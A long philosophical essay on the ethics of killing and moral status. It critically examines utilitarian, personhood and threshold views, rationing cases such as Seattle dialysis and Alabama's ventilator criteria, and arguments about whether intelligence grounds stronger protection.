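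The regime called all this euthanasia. Foot (1977), in *Euthanasia*, objected that the word should apply only where someone chooses death for the sake of the person who dies. The Nazi victims died because others thought them useless and a burden, and a painless method would not have changed that. (Foot's figure of 275,000 people gassed is too high, and is closer to the total for all the killings of disabled people.)

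### Utilitarianism and the costly patient

In utilitarian theory, "utility" means welfare, and a person's own welfare counts however little she does for anyone else. Critics who accuse utilitarians of valuing people only for their usefulness may be confusing the two meanings of the word. If a retired woman enjoys her garden, her enjoyment adds as much to the total as the same enjoyment in a surgeon. Hoche left this kind of welfare out of his accounts, which included the cost of the patients' food and heating but not any pleasure they took in being fed and warm.

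What a person does for others also counts, because it affects other people's welfare. An act utilitarian therefore has more reason to keep the surgeon alive than the gardener, other things being equal. This creates a difficulty. Suppose the gardener becomes ill and needs care so expensive that the same money would save three younger people. She wants to live and would have two more happy years. If killing her were the only way to free the money, and had no other effects, the act utilitarian would have to favour killing her, because the other three would gain more than she would lose, even with her two years counted in full.

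Utilitarians reply that the example leaves out most of what matters in real life. Von Galen's warning about the loss of trust in doctors applies here too, and there are ways to save money without killing anyone. Some utilitarians add that a person with a strong desire to go on living loses more by being killed than a count of her pleasures suggests. This argument depends on her being aware of a future, and it is important in Peter Singer's account of persons.

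Another reply is R. M. Hare's argument in *Moral Thinking* (1981) that people who weighed up the consequences of each killing would make bad mistakes, because they have too little information and easily deceive themselves in their own favour. He thought utilitarians should therefore bring people up with a firm disposition against killing, and leave the full calculation to calmer moments, when choosing which dispositions to encourage. Binding's remark about mistaken killings illustrates Hare's worry. Binding was clever, but he had decided in advance that certain patients were worthless, and so found it easy to discount the harm of killing someone by mistake.

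These replies make it very unlikely that a utilitarian would support a policy of killing costly people. They do not show that killing the gardener would wrong her in particular, which is what non-utilitarians believe. Readers who want a theory to explain why it would wrong her have a reason to reject utilitarianism. But utilitarianism does not treat people as worthless once they stop working, so that is not a reason to reject it.

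### Choosing whom to rescue

Doctors sometimes have to choose whom to save, and usefulness has influenced their choices. In 1960 Belding Scribner, a physician in Seattle, developed a device that let patients with failed kidneys use a dialysis machine repeatedly, so they could live for years with a condition that had been fatal. When the city's dialysis centre opened in 1962, it could treat only a few of those who needed it. After doctors had excluded unsuitable patients, a committee of seven, mostly laypeople, decided who got a place. Shana Alexander described its meetings in *Life* magazine that November. The members considered each candidate's income, marriage, dependent children, education, occupation and future potential, and some gave weight to churchgoing and community service.

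The committee members were volunteers doing an unpleasant job without agreed rules. But they measured something closer to respectability than to usefulness, and they naturally favoured people like themselves. In 1968 the legal scholars David Sanders and Jesse Dukeminier remarked that the Pacific Northwest was no place for a Henry David Thoreau with bad kidneys. Thoreau lived alone in a hut, went to jail for not paying a tax and held few steady jobs, so he would have done badly on most of the committee's criteria. Yet his books have been useful to readers for more than 150 years. In 1972 Congress extended public insurance to nearly all patients with kidney failure, which largely removed the need to choose between them.

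Priority for health workers in a pandemic is easier to defend. Ezekiel Emanuel and colleagues argued in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2020 that front-line workers should come first for tests, vaccines and intensive care, partly because other patients depend on them, a reason also found in the Malaysian protocols. They admitted that a nurse who needs a ventilator may not recover in time to help anyone. Her priority then needs another justification, such as recognizing the risk she took or keeping her colleagues coming to work.

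The Seattle committee judged people's lives as a whole, while pandemic priority depends on one task in one emergency. A hospital cleaner may qualify ahead of a famous novelist, but only until the emergency ends. The nurse goes first so that more people can survive, including those who have to wait, whereas giving a banker a dialysis machine in Seattle didn't improve the chances of anyone else on the waiting list.

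Even a justified priority of this kind doesn't permit killing. The hospital weighed the retired patient's claim to a fair chance of a bed against other patients' claims, but his claim not to be killed was not up for weighing. If the nurse needed a kidney instead of a bed, she would be just as useful, but the surgeons could not take one from him by force, let alone kill him for it. Foot's cases of the scarce drug and the serum differ in the same way.

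The case is harder when the retired patient is already on the only ventilator. Emanuel and colleagues thought that doctors may take it away to save others and that doing so is not killing. Some people find this hard to accept, since the doctor's action leads to his death. Anyone who thinks removing the ventilator is killing can still support giving health workers priority for unused ones.

### A duty to die

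In *Is There a Duty to Die?* (1997), the American philosopher John Hardwig argued that someone can have a duty to end her life, or to refuse treatment, when caring for her would ruin the lives of the people who love her. One of his examples is an 87-year-old woman dying of heart failure, who had less than an even chance of living six more months. She was lucid, terrified of death, and asked for every available treatment. She lived for nearly two years. By then her 55-year-old daughter, who had looked after her, had lost her savings, home, job and career. Hardwig asks whether it is a greater burden to lose a 50 per cent chance of six more months of life at 87 or to lose all of that at 55.

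This is a much more serious argument than Hoche's. Hardwig bases it on the obligations he thinks family members have to one another, not on any claim that the mother's life has little worth. He thinks that serious illness does not cancel these obligations, and that excusing the old from all of them would mean no longer treating them as moral agents. We do admire people who give up a great deal, sometimes even their lives, for their children.

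But one can admire a sacrifice without thinking it a duty. The daughter's losses were terrible, but she could have recovered from some of them, whereas her mother's death would have been permanent. The losses were also largely due to the way her country pays for care. With public insurance for long-term nursing, she might have lost only some sleep and a few holidays to the same illness. It seems wrong to ask the mother to die because this insurance doesn't exist, at least before asking taxpayers to provide it. Hardwig can answer that people have to decide what to do in the society they live in, and that the daughter has bills to pay whether or not a reform is ever passed. This is true, but it makes the duty a result of other people's failure to help, and those people are poorly placed to insist on it.

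Even if Hardwig is right, nobody else gains permission to kill the mother. A rich man may have a duty to give money to charity, but taking it from his wallet is still theft. The argument also cannot apply directly to a man with advanced dementia, because someone who no longer understands obligations cannot have a duty to act on them.

Mary Warnock, a British philosopher who had chaired the government's inquiry into embryo research, applied similar ideas to dementia. In a 2008 interview with *Life and Work*, the magazine of the Church of Scotland, she said that people with dementia were wasting their families' lives and the National Health Service's resources. She thought that people who desperately wanted to die because they were a burden to their family or the state should be allowed to, and that there was nothing wrong with feeling one ought to die for the sake of others. Neil Hunt, the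 head of the Alzheimer's Society, called her remarks callous and replied that, with good care, people can have a good quality of life until very late in the disease.

Hunt's factual reply matters because Warnock's remark left out what the person with dementia still enjoys. But even if she enjoys very little, "wasting" is the wrong word, since she has not chosen to use up anyone's time. Her husband may be exhausted and need far more help than he gets, and still think that looking after her is the best use he can make of these years. Warnock's claim that concern for others can be a respectable reason for wanting to die is easier to defend. She was talking about people who want to die, so her remarks, though harsh, did not imply that others may kill people with dementia because their care is expensive.

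### Assisted dying and the fear of being a burden

Hardwig and Warnock both relied on the wishes or decisions of the person who would die, as do laws on assisted dying. These laws allow a doctor to help a patient die, or in some countries to end her life, when she asks for it and meets certain medical conditions. Opponents sometimes compare them with the Nazi programme. The two are historically connected, because Binding defended killing patients who ask to die in the same pamphlet in which he defended killing patients who cannot ask. But one can accept his proposal for patients who ask to die and still reject the killing of those who cannot ask.

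A patient's request to die and her supposed low worth are different justifications for killing her, and changing one fact at a time separates them. If she withdraws her request, the justification based on it disappears, but the one based on low worth is unaffected. If she turns out to be rich or indispensable at work, she can no longer be judged useless, but her request counts as much as it did before. The Nazis killed people regardless of whether they had asked to die. A law that lets a dying surgeon and a dying pensioner ask for help on the same terms relies on their requests, since it takes no account of how useful they are.

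Some critics, including many disabled people, are not satisfied with this answer. They argue that if only the request mattered, a healthy young man who wanted to die would also qualify. Instead, we try to talk him out of it and offer assistance only to people who are ill or disabled, which suggests that we agree with those people that their lives are not worth living. Defenders reply that a dying woman has little time to change her mind and that her illness makes her suffering harder to relieve. This is a good reply for patients in their last months, but it is less convincing where the law also covers people who could live for decades, as Canada's does.

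The other main worry is that people may ask to die because they feel useless. In Oregon, which has allowed assisted dying since 1997, doctors reported that about 43 per cent of those who died under the law in 2023 had mentioned concern about being a burden on family, friends or caregivers, and about nine in ten had mentioned losing their autonomy. In Canada, a little under half of those who had an assisted death that year felt they were a burden. Patients can give several reasons, so these figures do not show that anyone asked to die only because they felt like a burden.

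Terminally ill patients in general, not just those who ask for help to die, worry about being a burden. In 2007 Christine McPherson and colleagues reviewed research on patients near the end of life and found that between 19 and 65 per cent of terminally ill patients were seriously troubled by this worry. In the same year Margaret Battin and colleagues used data from Oregon and the Netherlands to examine whether assisted dying fell more heavily on vulnerable groups. They found no higher rates of assisted dying among the old, the poor or people with disabilities. This counts against the fear that assisted dying would mainly end the lives of people whom society finds costly. It is weaker evidence against pressure on individuals, because the rate among old people could be normal even if some of them had asked to die for their children's sake.

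David Velleman, an American philosopher, describes a subtler form of pressure. As long as nobody can choose to die, an old woman doesn't have to explain why she is still alive. Once she has the choice, she may feel that her relatives expect her to justify staying alive, even if they say nothing and would be horrified to learn what she was thinking. Offering the choice therefore harms some people who never use it, but refusing it also harms patients who are suffering and would have asked to die whether or not they were a burden to anyone.

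A doctor cannot tell from a ticked box which kind of patient she has, but she can ask the woman whether she would still want to die if someone else paid for her care and her daughter could go back to work. If the woman says no, she is asking to die because she lacks help, and the doctor's first task is to try to find it.

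## Intelligence, reason and self-awareness

A retired woman whom nobody needs may still plan her week and know who she is, so her mind is a natural place to look for a reason not to kill her. Most philosophers appeal to self-awareness or practical reason, because they can explain what these have to do with killing, and few appeal to skill at solving problems. In *Infanticide and moral consistency*, McMahan (2013) points out that a being must be self-aware to care about the life it would lose, and autonomous to be frustrated in directing that life. Skill at number puzzles has no such connection with killing, since someone who is hopeless at them can dread death as much as anyone.

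The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes three ways of basing moral status on intelligence, reason or self-awareness. Some philosophers argue that a being that can look ahead has a stronger interest in its future. Kantians argue that an autonomous will deserves respect. Contractualists appeal to relationships in which people can justify their actions to one another. In practice these accounts protect much the same beings, and none clearly includes newborns. A contractualist, though, might have to exclude psychopaths, who can plan ahead but may be unable to respond to other people's claims.

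### Fletcher's IQ cut-offs

Joseph Fletcher, an Episcopalian theologian and bioethicist, proposed IQ cut-offs for personhood. His 1972 list of fifteen signs of "humanhood", reproduced in *What Is a Person?* (Glenn, 2018), begins with minimum intelligence and includes self-awareness, a sense of time, concern for others, curiosity and a functioning neocortex, the outer layer of the brain. *Personhood in the Bioethics Literature* (Macklin, 1983) quotes the cut-offs from a 1979 version. Fletcher considered anyone with an IQ below 40 on the Stanford-Binet test "questionably a person", and anyone below 20 not a person.

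An IQ is a poor measure for this purpose because it compares people with others of their own age. An average four-year-old scores 100, but a man of forty who scores 40 can probably solve problems that she can't. If the population became cleverer and the test-makers adjusted the scale, a man who had scored 41 could drop to 38 without losing any ability, and Fletcher would then have to call him questionably a person. Very low scores are also unreliable. Many modern tests don't go below 40, and a person who can't follow the instructions or control her hands will do badly whatever she understands.

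Fletcher could reply that a low score is only a sign that someone has no self-awareness or other mental life. He claimed that the people then called "idiots" had no mind at all, but many people with the most severe intellectual disabilities recognise their carers, enjoy music and feel pain. And if the score is only evidence of self-awareness, then self-awareness is the criterion, and we would learn more about it by spending a week with the person than by testing them. Fletcher himself wavered. In a second article, in 1974, he named a working neocortex as the essential sign. Most people with very low scores have one, yet he printed the cut-offs again in 1979.

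Fletcher did not state clearly what we may do to someone who scores below 20. Macklin infers that, on his view, we could treat such people as we treat animals, and perhaps sacrifice them for the benefit of others. She notes that he judged acts by their consequences and gave no weight to rights, and she suspects that sacrificing people for the greater good seems less objectionable after defining them as nonpersons. This is a reason to be suspicious of his definition, but not a reason to think it false. A stronger objection is that he never explained how the score relates to what makes killing wrong.

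### Tooley's argument from desire

Tooley does offer such a connection, between self-awareness and the right to life. His condition for that right is the conclusion of an argument about desires:

1. A being can have a right to something only if it is able to want it.
2. A right to life is a right to go on existing as a subject of experiences.
3. A being can want to go on existing in this way only if it has the concept of a continuing self and believes that it is one.
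4. So a being can have a right to life only if it has this concept and this belief.

Tooley bases step 1 on how rights work. If a man asks his neighbour to knock down his old shed, she doesn't violate his right to it by doing so. Tooley infers that having a right to something means, roughly, that if you want it, others are obliged not to take it away. He adds that you must be capable of wanting it. This explains his view of the newborn kitten, which can want a pain to stop but cannot want to be alive next year.

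To support step 2, Tooley imagined a future technique for reprogramming an adult's brain that would leave the body alive but with entirely different memories, beliefs and character. He thought this would violate the adult's right to life even though no organism had died, so the right could not simply be a right to keep one's body alive.

The argument seems to permit killing unconscious people. Ordinary sleep is not much of a problem, since a sleeping woman still wants to see her children grow up, just as she still knows her address. A patient in a deep coma is a harder case. Tooley therefore revised step 1 so that one can violate a person's right to something if he wants it, or if he would want it now were he not emotionally disturbed, temporarily unconscious or conditioned to want the opposite. This protects the coma patient, a depressed teenager who says he wishes he were dead, and a slave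 whose owners have trained him not to want freedom.

These answers seem correct, but Tooley seems to have chosen the exceptions to produce them. If we may ask what the patient would want if he were awake, why not ask what a newborn would want if she could think about her future? In a 1983 book, also called *Abortion and Infanticide*, Tooley gave a more principled account. Desires someone has at other times can count, but only if they belong to the same subject of experiences. The patient had plans before his coma and will have them again. The newborn has never had any, and Tooley thinks she has too little mental connection with the adult she would become for the adult's wishes to count as hers.

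Even this version has trouble with the case of a woman in a coma who will wake in good health but with no memories and a new character. Most of us think it would be as wrong to kill her as to kill any other patient. Tooley seems committed to the view that the person she was no longer exists and that the patient who remains has no right to life.

Tooley accepted that his argument permits killing newborns. He suggested that society might allow it for a period such as the first week, until psychologists could establish when a child begins to think of itself as a continuing subject. An abstract of his argument calls the conclusion tentative because, as Tooley recognised, studies of the developing brain could change it. He would also have to deny a right to life to anyone too profoundly disabled ever to acquire the concept of a self, but he thought that adult cats, dogs and polar bears might have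 that right.

*Beyond infanticide* raises the objection that an account that permits infanticide also fails to forbid much more repugnant acts. Suppose a surgeon keeps a healthy newborn under anaesthetic and uses her for spare organs. A right not to be tortured would not protect her, because she feels nothing.

Step 1 is probably the weakest part of the argument. It fits the shed, which the owner can give up whenever he likes, but it fits less well where a right exists to protect someone who cannot yet look after herself. A baby cannot want a vaccination or an inheritance, but many people think she can have a right to both. If rights can protect what is good for someone as well as what she can want, a newborn could have a right to life because her life would be good for her.

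### Warren's five traits

Mary Anne Warren, an American philosopher, relied on several capacities. In a 1973 article on abortion, she imagined a space traveller who meets unknown beings and has to decide whether they are persons or possible food. She suggested looking for five traits:

- consciousness, and in particular the capacity to feel pain
- a developed ability to solve new and relatively complex problems
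- activity that neither genes nor outside forces directly control
- the ability to communicate about indefinitely many subjects
- self-awareness.

Warren did not require a being to have all five traits to count as a person. She thought the first two might be enough, and that the first three probably were. Macklin complains that Warren never settled how many were needed, but for her argument about abortion, Warren needed only the claim that a being with none of the traits is not a person.

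A newborn can feel pain but has no developed ability to reason. Warren concluded that killing a newborn is not murder. She still thought it wrong, at least in a country where other people want to adopt the baby or would rather pay for its care than see it killed. As Macklin points out, neither reason concerns the baby's own interests. Warren also held that human beings with no appreciable mental capacity are not persons, which leaves profoundly disabled people with the same indirect protection. She later changed her view, and in *Moral Status* (1997) extended the same basic rights to human beings who are sentient but not capable of moral agency.

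### Singer on persons and replaceability

In *Practical Ethics* (1979), the Australian philosopher Peter Singer used "person" for a rational and self-aware being that knows it has a past and a future. He was then a preference utilitarian, judging acts by how far they satisfy or frustrate what everyone affected wants. On this view, killing a person frustrates nearly everything she wants, because most of it lies in the future, while a being that lives from moment to moment has no plans that killing it could frustrate.

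Killing such a being is still a loss, because it would have enjoyed more of its life, but Singer thought that another being could make up for that loss. Suppose a farmer painlessly kills a contented hen and replaces her with an equally contented one that would not otherwise have existed. If only the total amount of pleasure matters, nothing has been lost. Singer called beings like the hen replaceable. The argument does not defend factory farming, since it assumes a good life and a painless death. One can avoid its conclusion by counting only beings that already exist, because then the new hen's pleasure cannot make up for the old one's death.

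Singer applied the same reasoning to newborns, who are not persons in his sense. He discussed a baby with haemophilia whose parents will have a second, healthy child only if the first one dies. If the second child would have a happier life and the killing had no bad effects on anyone else, it would be right to kill the first on the total view. He and Helga Kuhse later suggested that a newborn might not acquire a full right to life until 28 days after birth. Someone too disabled ever to become self-aware would also not be a person, but her pain would count as much as anyone's, and her family's love could be a strong reason not to kill her.

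It is hard to believe that one child can make up for the death of another in this way. The parents might get as much joy from their second child and still be right to think that the first had lost everything. In a 1980 review of Singer's book, the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart asked why, if satisfied preferences are what matters, we can't replace persons too, by creating new people whose preferences we satisfy.

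Singer first answered that an unsatisfied preference is like a debt. Creating a new preference and satisfying it only clears the debt, so it cannot compensate for frustrating someone else's preference. On this view, even a very happy child leaves a small debt if one of her wishes goes unfulfilled, and it would have been better, as far as she is concerned, not to have her. Singer came to find this unacceptable, and he has since given up preference utilitarianism for the view that only the quality of experience matters in itself. That view makes it even harder to explain why a person is irreplaceable. He can point out that people would live in fear if others could replace them, but this gives no reason against a killing that nobody discovers.

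### McMahan's two tiers

In *The Ethics of Killing* (2002), Jeff McMahan kept Singer's emphasis on mental capacities but did not judge every killing by how much the victim would lose. In his view, persons, who are beings above a threshold of self-awareness and reason, are owed respect, and killing one is wrong even if she has little good life left. Below the threshold, the strength of the reason against killing a being depends on its stake in its own future, and a large enough gain to others can outweigh that reason.

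McMahan illustrates the difference with a very old woman and a young chimpanzee. The chimpanzee may have more good years to lose, but most of us think it would be worse to kill the woman. If so, the harm to the victim can't fully explain how wrong a killing is, and McMahan attributes the rest to the woman's higher moral status. His view therefore protects a lucid woman of 85 more securely than a utilitarian's does.

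McMahan puts newborns below the threshold, but he thinks killing one is normally much worse than killing a chimpanzee. The baby would lose a longer and richer life, and this loss is greater even when discounted for her weak mental connection to that future. There is also rarely a strong reason to kill a baby, since other people can take over her care. Still, his view implies that killing a newborn orphan might be justified if her organs could save several older children, and McMahan has admitted that he accepts this implication only with considerable unease. A profoundly disabled adult whose capacities resemble an animal's has no richer life ahead of her to lose, so McMahan has to rely mainly on her family's special reasons to protect her.

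McMahan argues that most people already give infants a lower status, and as evidence he recalls advising a hospital's ethics committee. The parents of an unborn child with Down's syndrome and a fatal but treatable heart condition planned to refuse surgery after the birth, and everyone else on the committee accepted this. McMahan objected that nobody would let a two-year-old die for the same reason. But he also told the members that they would not have let an infant without Down's syndrome die, so the story could equally show that they undervalued people with the syndrome. Many hospitals once made such decisions and now would not, which suggests prejudice more than a settled belief about infants.

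### The argument from marginal cases

The accounts of Tooley, Singer and McMahan all raise the same question about animals, which philosophers usually present as the argument from marginal cases:

1. How strong a claim a being has not to be killed depends only on its present mental capacities.
2. Some human beings have no greater mental capacities than some animals.
3. So some animals have as strong a claim not to be killed as those human beings.

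Some writers prefer the name "argument from species overlap" because they do not want to call anyone marginal. The conclusion leaves open how strong the claims are, so someone certain that we may not kill any of these human beings can infer that we may not kill the animals either, while someone certain that we may kill the animals can infer that we may kill the human beings.

Laboratories use primates in painful and often fatal experiments, but researchers may not enrol people with severe cognitive disabilities in an experiment unless, among other conditions, it is likely to benefit them and its risks are negligible. This applies even to people who understand the research no better than a monkey does. One could make the rules consistent by protecting the monkeys or by experimenting on the people. Most philosophers who use the argument want to protect the monkeys. In 2015 the US National Institutes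 of Health took a step in this direction by ending its support for biomedical research on chimpanzees.

McMahan thinks that our beliefs about both human beings and animals have to change, but that our beliefs about animals have to change more. He does not think we can give every animal the protection we now give human beings, because of babies with anencephaly, who can never be conscious. If killing such a baby is seriously wrong, and species makes no difference, then killing an animal that can never be conscious must also be seriously wrong, which he finds unacceptable. But lowering our protection of human beings even slightly also has disturbing results. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that if human beings and animals shared a much lower level of protection, scientists could use some disabled people in any harmful experiment they now perform on comparable animals.

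One objection to the argument is that potential capacities matter too. A newborn may be no more self-aware than a pig, but she will probably learn to talk and make plans, and the pig will not. The philosopher Joel Feinberg replied that having the potential to qualify for a right is different from having the right. At six, Jimmy Carter was a potential president of the United States, but he had no authority over the army. This shows that potential does not always bring the same rights as actually qualifying for them. But a right not to be killed may be less like a president's powers than like a child's right to an education, which she has because of what she can become.

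Tooley tested the idea that potential alone gives high moral status by imagining a chemical that would enable a kitten to develop a human mind. He thought it would not be seriously wrong to kill a kitten that had been injected with it. McMahan tried a similar test on his students. He told them that researchers had given chimpanzees ten years of intensive training and that some had reached the mental level of a four-year-old child. He asked whether this meant that some chimpanzees had always had the same moral status as us. The students tended to say no, and McMahan then confessed that he had made up the research. He concluded that most of them did not really believe that potential alone gives high status.

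The test is less decisive than it looks, because an infant needs only food, care and ordinary company to develop her mind, while the chimpanzees needed a decade of special training. A defender of potential can say that only the infant's kind of potential matters. But this defence doesn't cover people born with brains that will never support self-awareness. They have no more potential for it than a chimpanzee, unless "potential" means only that they are human, and species membership is a different ground for protection.

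### Kittay's reply

Eva Kittay, an American philosopher whose daughter Sesha has profound cognitive disabilities, replied to McMahan in 2005. She thinks he underestimates what people like Sesha can do. Sesha does not speak, but she loves music and is deeply attached to the people around her. Kittay doubts that there is good reason to place any human being in the category McMahan describes. McMahan answers that a child's brain develops gradually, so it would be surprising if development had never stopped before self-awareness began. He is probably right that such people exist. But Kittay's point still matters in practice, because a doctor has no reliable way of knowing that someone like Sesha is one of them.

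Kittay also denies that a being's status depends only on its own characteristics. Sesha is somebody's daughter, and Kittay thinks a mother cannot raise a child properly in a society that regards the child as less than a person. McMahan compares loyalty to one's own species to aggressive nationalism. Kittay thinks family is a better comparison, because people can give their relatives special care without despising other people's relatives.

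The comparison with families explains why Kittay has special duties to Sesha, and perhaps why the rest of us should support them both. It does not explain why an animal should have less protection from being killed, because loving your own children doesn't make it permissible to kill other people's. Kittay can accept this and argue that we should protect animals much better than we do, without reducing Sesha's protection. But McMahan will then ask what protects a disabled person who has no family.

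Many disabled people and their relatives object to the very comparison with animals. The officials von Galen attacked had treated patients like worn-out livestock, and institutions have long justified neglecting disabled people by likening them to animals. Readers will think of actual people, and so may the officials who decide on their care, even if philosophers say they mean only an imaginary group defined by its lack of self-awareness. Some critics add that the comparison is unnecessary, because describing what factory farming does to pigs is enough to show that it is cruel.

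Philosophers who make the comparison reply that they want to improve the treatment of animals, and that an offensive argument can still be sound. Infants also cannot easily replace the example, because they have potential that pigs lack. These points are fair, but they do not excuse carelessness. Someone who needs an example of a human being without self-awareness can specify exactly that, instead of using a diagnosis that covers many self-aware people.

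### The Moorean reply

The English philosopher G. E. Moore offered to prove that the external world exists by holding up his hands. He was more certain that he had hands than that any sceptic's premise was true. In 2016 Benjamin Curtis and Simo Vehmas applied this reasoning to moral status. They claim that we are more certain that all human beings are morally equal, and morally superior to other animals, than that any argument to the contrary is sound. They conclude that we can reject the argument from marginal cases without knowing which premise is false.

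This is a reasonable way to respond to a puzzling argument. A student who sees a proof that 1 equals 2 should look for the mistake, and keep trusting arithmetic even if she can't find it. Critics object that moral convictions are less reliable than the sight of one's own hands, and point out that people have been just as certain that their own race was superior. McMahan thinks we should examine even our firmest convictions about status when they conflict with our other convictions, while Singer doesn't presume that such convictions have any authority.

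Singer's position is hard to hold consistently, because he too must eventually rely on a moral judgement that seems obviously true, such as that suffering matters. But the critics are right that certainty is not enough by itself. Curtis and Vehmas also combine two claims that deserve different degrees of confidence. It may be very hard to doubt that killing Sesha would be as wrong as killing anyone else, but it is much easier to doubt that humans are superior to every animal, particularly since we benefit from believing it. A reader could use the Moorean reply to defend Sesha's protection and remain undecided about the pig's.

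### Alabama's ventilator criteria

Some official medical guidelines have named mental disabilities as reasons to refuse life-saving treatment. In 2010 Alabama drew up criteria for rationing ventilators in an emergency with mass casualties. According to *OCR Reaches Early Case Resolution With Alabama* (2020), an announcement by the US Department of Health and Human Services, the criteria allegedly allowed hospitals to deny ventilators to people with "profound mental retardation" and "moderate to severe dementia". Doctors have conventionally linked the first diagnosis with an IQ below about 20 or 25, which is close to Fletcher's lower cut-off.

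Disability organisations complained to the department as the Covid-19 pandemic spread, on 24 March 2020 according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. In the Center for Public Representation's *Alabama Withdraws Discriminatory Ventilator Rationing Policy* (2020), one of the organisations described the criteria as an order to hospitals not to offer ventilators to the patients concerned. Alabama had issued new guidelines in February, but the old criteria were still on some state websites, and it was unclear whether hospitals could still apply them.

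On 8 April the department announced a settlement. Alabama agreed to remove the links, to state publicly that the criteria were not in effect, and not to single out particular disabilities or use fixed age limits in future. The department closed the case without finding that the state had broken the law, and its announcement mentions no patient who had been refused a ventilator.

Nothing in the announcement suggests that Alabama's officials held Fletcher's view of persons. They could have argued that they were trying to save as many lives as possible, and patients with advanced dementia are often frail and close to death. But a profound intellectual disability does not by itself show that a ventilator will fail. Two women of thirty with the same pneumonia may have the same chance of recovery even if one of them has such a disability. If a hospital refuses her a ventilator because of that diagnosis,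 it is hard to explain the choice except by a belief that her life is worth less. HHS objected for a similar reason to refusing treatment "simply because an individual has an intellectual disability", and wanted doctors to assess each patient individually.

The criteria were also far too broad for anyone who believes self-awareness is what matters. Many people with moderate dementia know who they are, worry about the future and can tell a doctor that they want to live. Tooley and McMahan would have no reason to put them below the threshold. Even a patient below it would have something to gain from treatment, so her lower status would not justify excluding her before anyone had considered how she might benefit.

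Eight days after the Alabama announcement, the department announced the result of a complaint against Pennsylvania, which also changed its rules. The state's guidelines had listed specific disabilities that would lower a patient's priority, according to HHS's *OCR Resolves Civil Rights Complaint Against Pennsylvania* (2020).

Both cases relied on general laws against discrimination, including section 504 of the Rehabilitation Act of 1973, which covers organisations that receive federal money. In 2024 the department issued more specific regulations under that section. They forbid a hospital to deny or limit treatment because it believes a disabled person's life has less value, or because it judges that she will burden her family or society. A doctor may still withhold a ventilator for a legitimate medical reason, such as that it would not help the patient survive.

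## Whether more intelligence brings more protection

Abraham Lincoln, in *Notes Regarding Slavery*, imagined a slaveholder who claims that white people's superior intellect entitles them to enslave Black people. Lincoln warned him that by this rule he must be "slave to the first man you meet, with an intellect superior to your own". He argued the same way against justifying slavery by skin colour or self-interest, since the slaveholder might meet someone paler or someone who would gain by enslaving him. The date of the note is uncertain, but its editors think Lincoln almost certainly wrote it after Congress passed the Kansas-Nebraska Act in 1854.

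In *Extract from Thomas Jefferson to Henri Grégoire* (1809), Thomas Jefferson replied to a French bishop who had sent him a book about Black writers. He said he would be glad to see his earlier doubts about Black people's intelligence completely refuted, but that "whatever be their degree of talent it is no measure of their rights". He added that Isaac Newton understood more than other people but was "not therefore Lord of the person or property of others".

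Writing privately that October in his *Letter from Thomas Jefferson to Joel Barlow*, Jefferson called this reply "a very soft answer" and belittled the bishop's evidence. He also kept people in slavery until he died. But the remark about Newton doesn't depend on his sincerity or on everyone being equally clever, so even if his doubts had been correct, they would not have justified slavery.

Both men were writing about slavery, and attacked the principle that more intelligent people have stronger rights than less intelligent people, perhaps including rights over them. One could hold a similar principle about killing, that the more intelligent someone is, the worse it is to kill her.

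Lincoln's argument works only against a rule that compares one person with another. The slaveholder could answer that he meant it is permissible to enslave people below a certain level of intelligence, and since he is above that level, a cleverer stranger may not enslave him. This would not have saved slavery, because many enslaved people were cleverer than many slaveholders, and slaveholders would have had to free them. But philosophers who make reason or self-awareness the criterion for protection from killing usually set such a threshold, and give everyone above it the same protection.

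### Three scores

Suppose a test measures whatever kind of intelligence matters morally, without the faults of an IQ test. Ann scores 39, Ben 41 and Clara 160, and the cut-off for full moral status is 40.

A scalar view ranks all three by score. If the reason against killing someone is proportional to their score, it is about 5 per cent stronger for Ben than for Ann, and nearly four times as strong for Clara as for Ben. A score of 40 has no special significance. But the view would let a man who murdered Ben argue in his defence that murdering Clara would have been worse.

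A threshold view gives Ben and Clara the same protection, although they are 119 points apart. It denies that protection to Ann, who is only two points below Ben. If a difference of two points can matter so much, it is hard to see why a difference of 119 should not matter at all.

*The Problem of Basic Equality* (Kirby 2024) calls this difficulty, in Richard Arneson's phrase, the "pressure of reason". If having some rationality gives a person worth, the presumption is that having more gives her more worth. Louis Pojman, another critic of equality, wrote that if reason is all that makes us valuable, "then the more of it the better". The presumption can be wrong, but defenders of equality have to explain why it is.

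Many rules do not give people more for scoring higher. A driver who passed her test without a mistake has no more right to use the road than one who only just passed. But examiners chose the pass mark for driving and could have chosen another, whereas choosing a pass mark for intelligence cannot make it permissible to kill someone who falls below it.

### Points inside a circle

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971, revised 1999), Rawls calls the property of falling within certain limits a range property. Being inside a circle is one, and he compares it to having equal status. Scoring at least 40 is another, and Clara has it to no greater degree than Ben.

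Rawls thinks the range property that matters is moral personality. A moral person can have a conception of her own good, in the form of a plan of life, and a sense of justice, at least to a minimum degree. Someone with an exceptional sense of justice might make a good judge and deserve the benefits of that position, but she has the same basic rights as everyone else. Rawls was writing about justice and liberty more than about killing. He claimed that moral personality is sufficient for equal justice, but left open whether it is necessary.

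Rawls also tried to explain why people doubt that equality can rest on natural abilities. He thought they were assuming that we should maximise something, such as satisfaction. If we should, differences in how much satisfaction people can produce or enjoy might justify unequal rights. His own theory isn't based on maximising anything, so it gives us no reason to look for these differences.

This is a good reply to someone who assumes that rights must vary with ability, but the circle shows only that people who differ in ability can have equal rights. We could also draw a smaller circle around everyone who scores at least 150, and everyone in it would be equally inside. We still need a reason to draw the circle at 40 and to ignore how far inside it someone is.

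McMahan (2008), in *Challenges to Human Equality*, presses both points, even though his own earlier theory relied on a threshold. He asks how a capacity can be important enough to put someone above the line if its further development makes no difference. He also notes that each of us began life below the line and developed gradually, so it is implausible that we suddenly became everyone else's equal. The line is also hard to place, because one low enough to include very young children should probably include chimpanzees too, while one high enough to exclude every animal will also exclude young children and some adults. Arneson similarly doubted that anyone could find a non-arbitrary place for the line.

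Rawls can answer the first question by saying that moral personality enables people to take part in an agreement about how to treat one another. He thought we owe justice to those who can give it in return. Being brilliant doesn't make someone more of a participant, just as being clever doesn't make someone's promise more of a promise. Ben and Clara therefore have equal claims under the agreement. But this doesn't explain why killing Ann would be less wrong, since she could be happy and afraid of death even if she couldn't take part in any agreement.

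### Refusing to look inside

Rawls explained how people could be equal despite their different abilities, but critics wanted a stronger reason to ignore the differences. Carter (2011), in *Respect and the Basis of Equality*, argues that respect provides one, because respecting people means treating them as "opaque" and paying attention only to their outward features as agents. For example, an official at a polling station checks a voter's name and gives her a ballot paper. It would be insulting to question her first about how well she understood the candidates' policies, even if some voters understand them much better than others.

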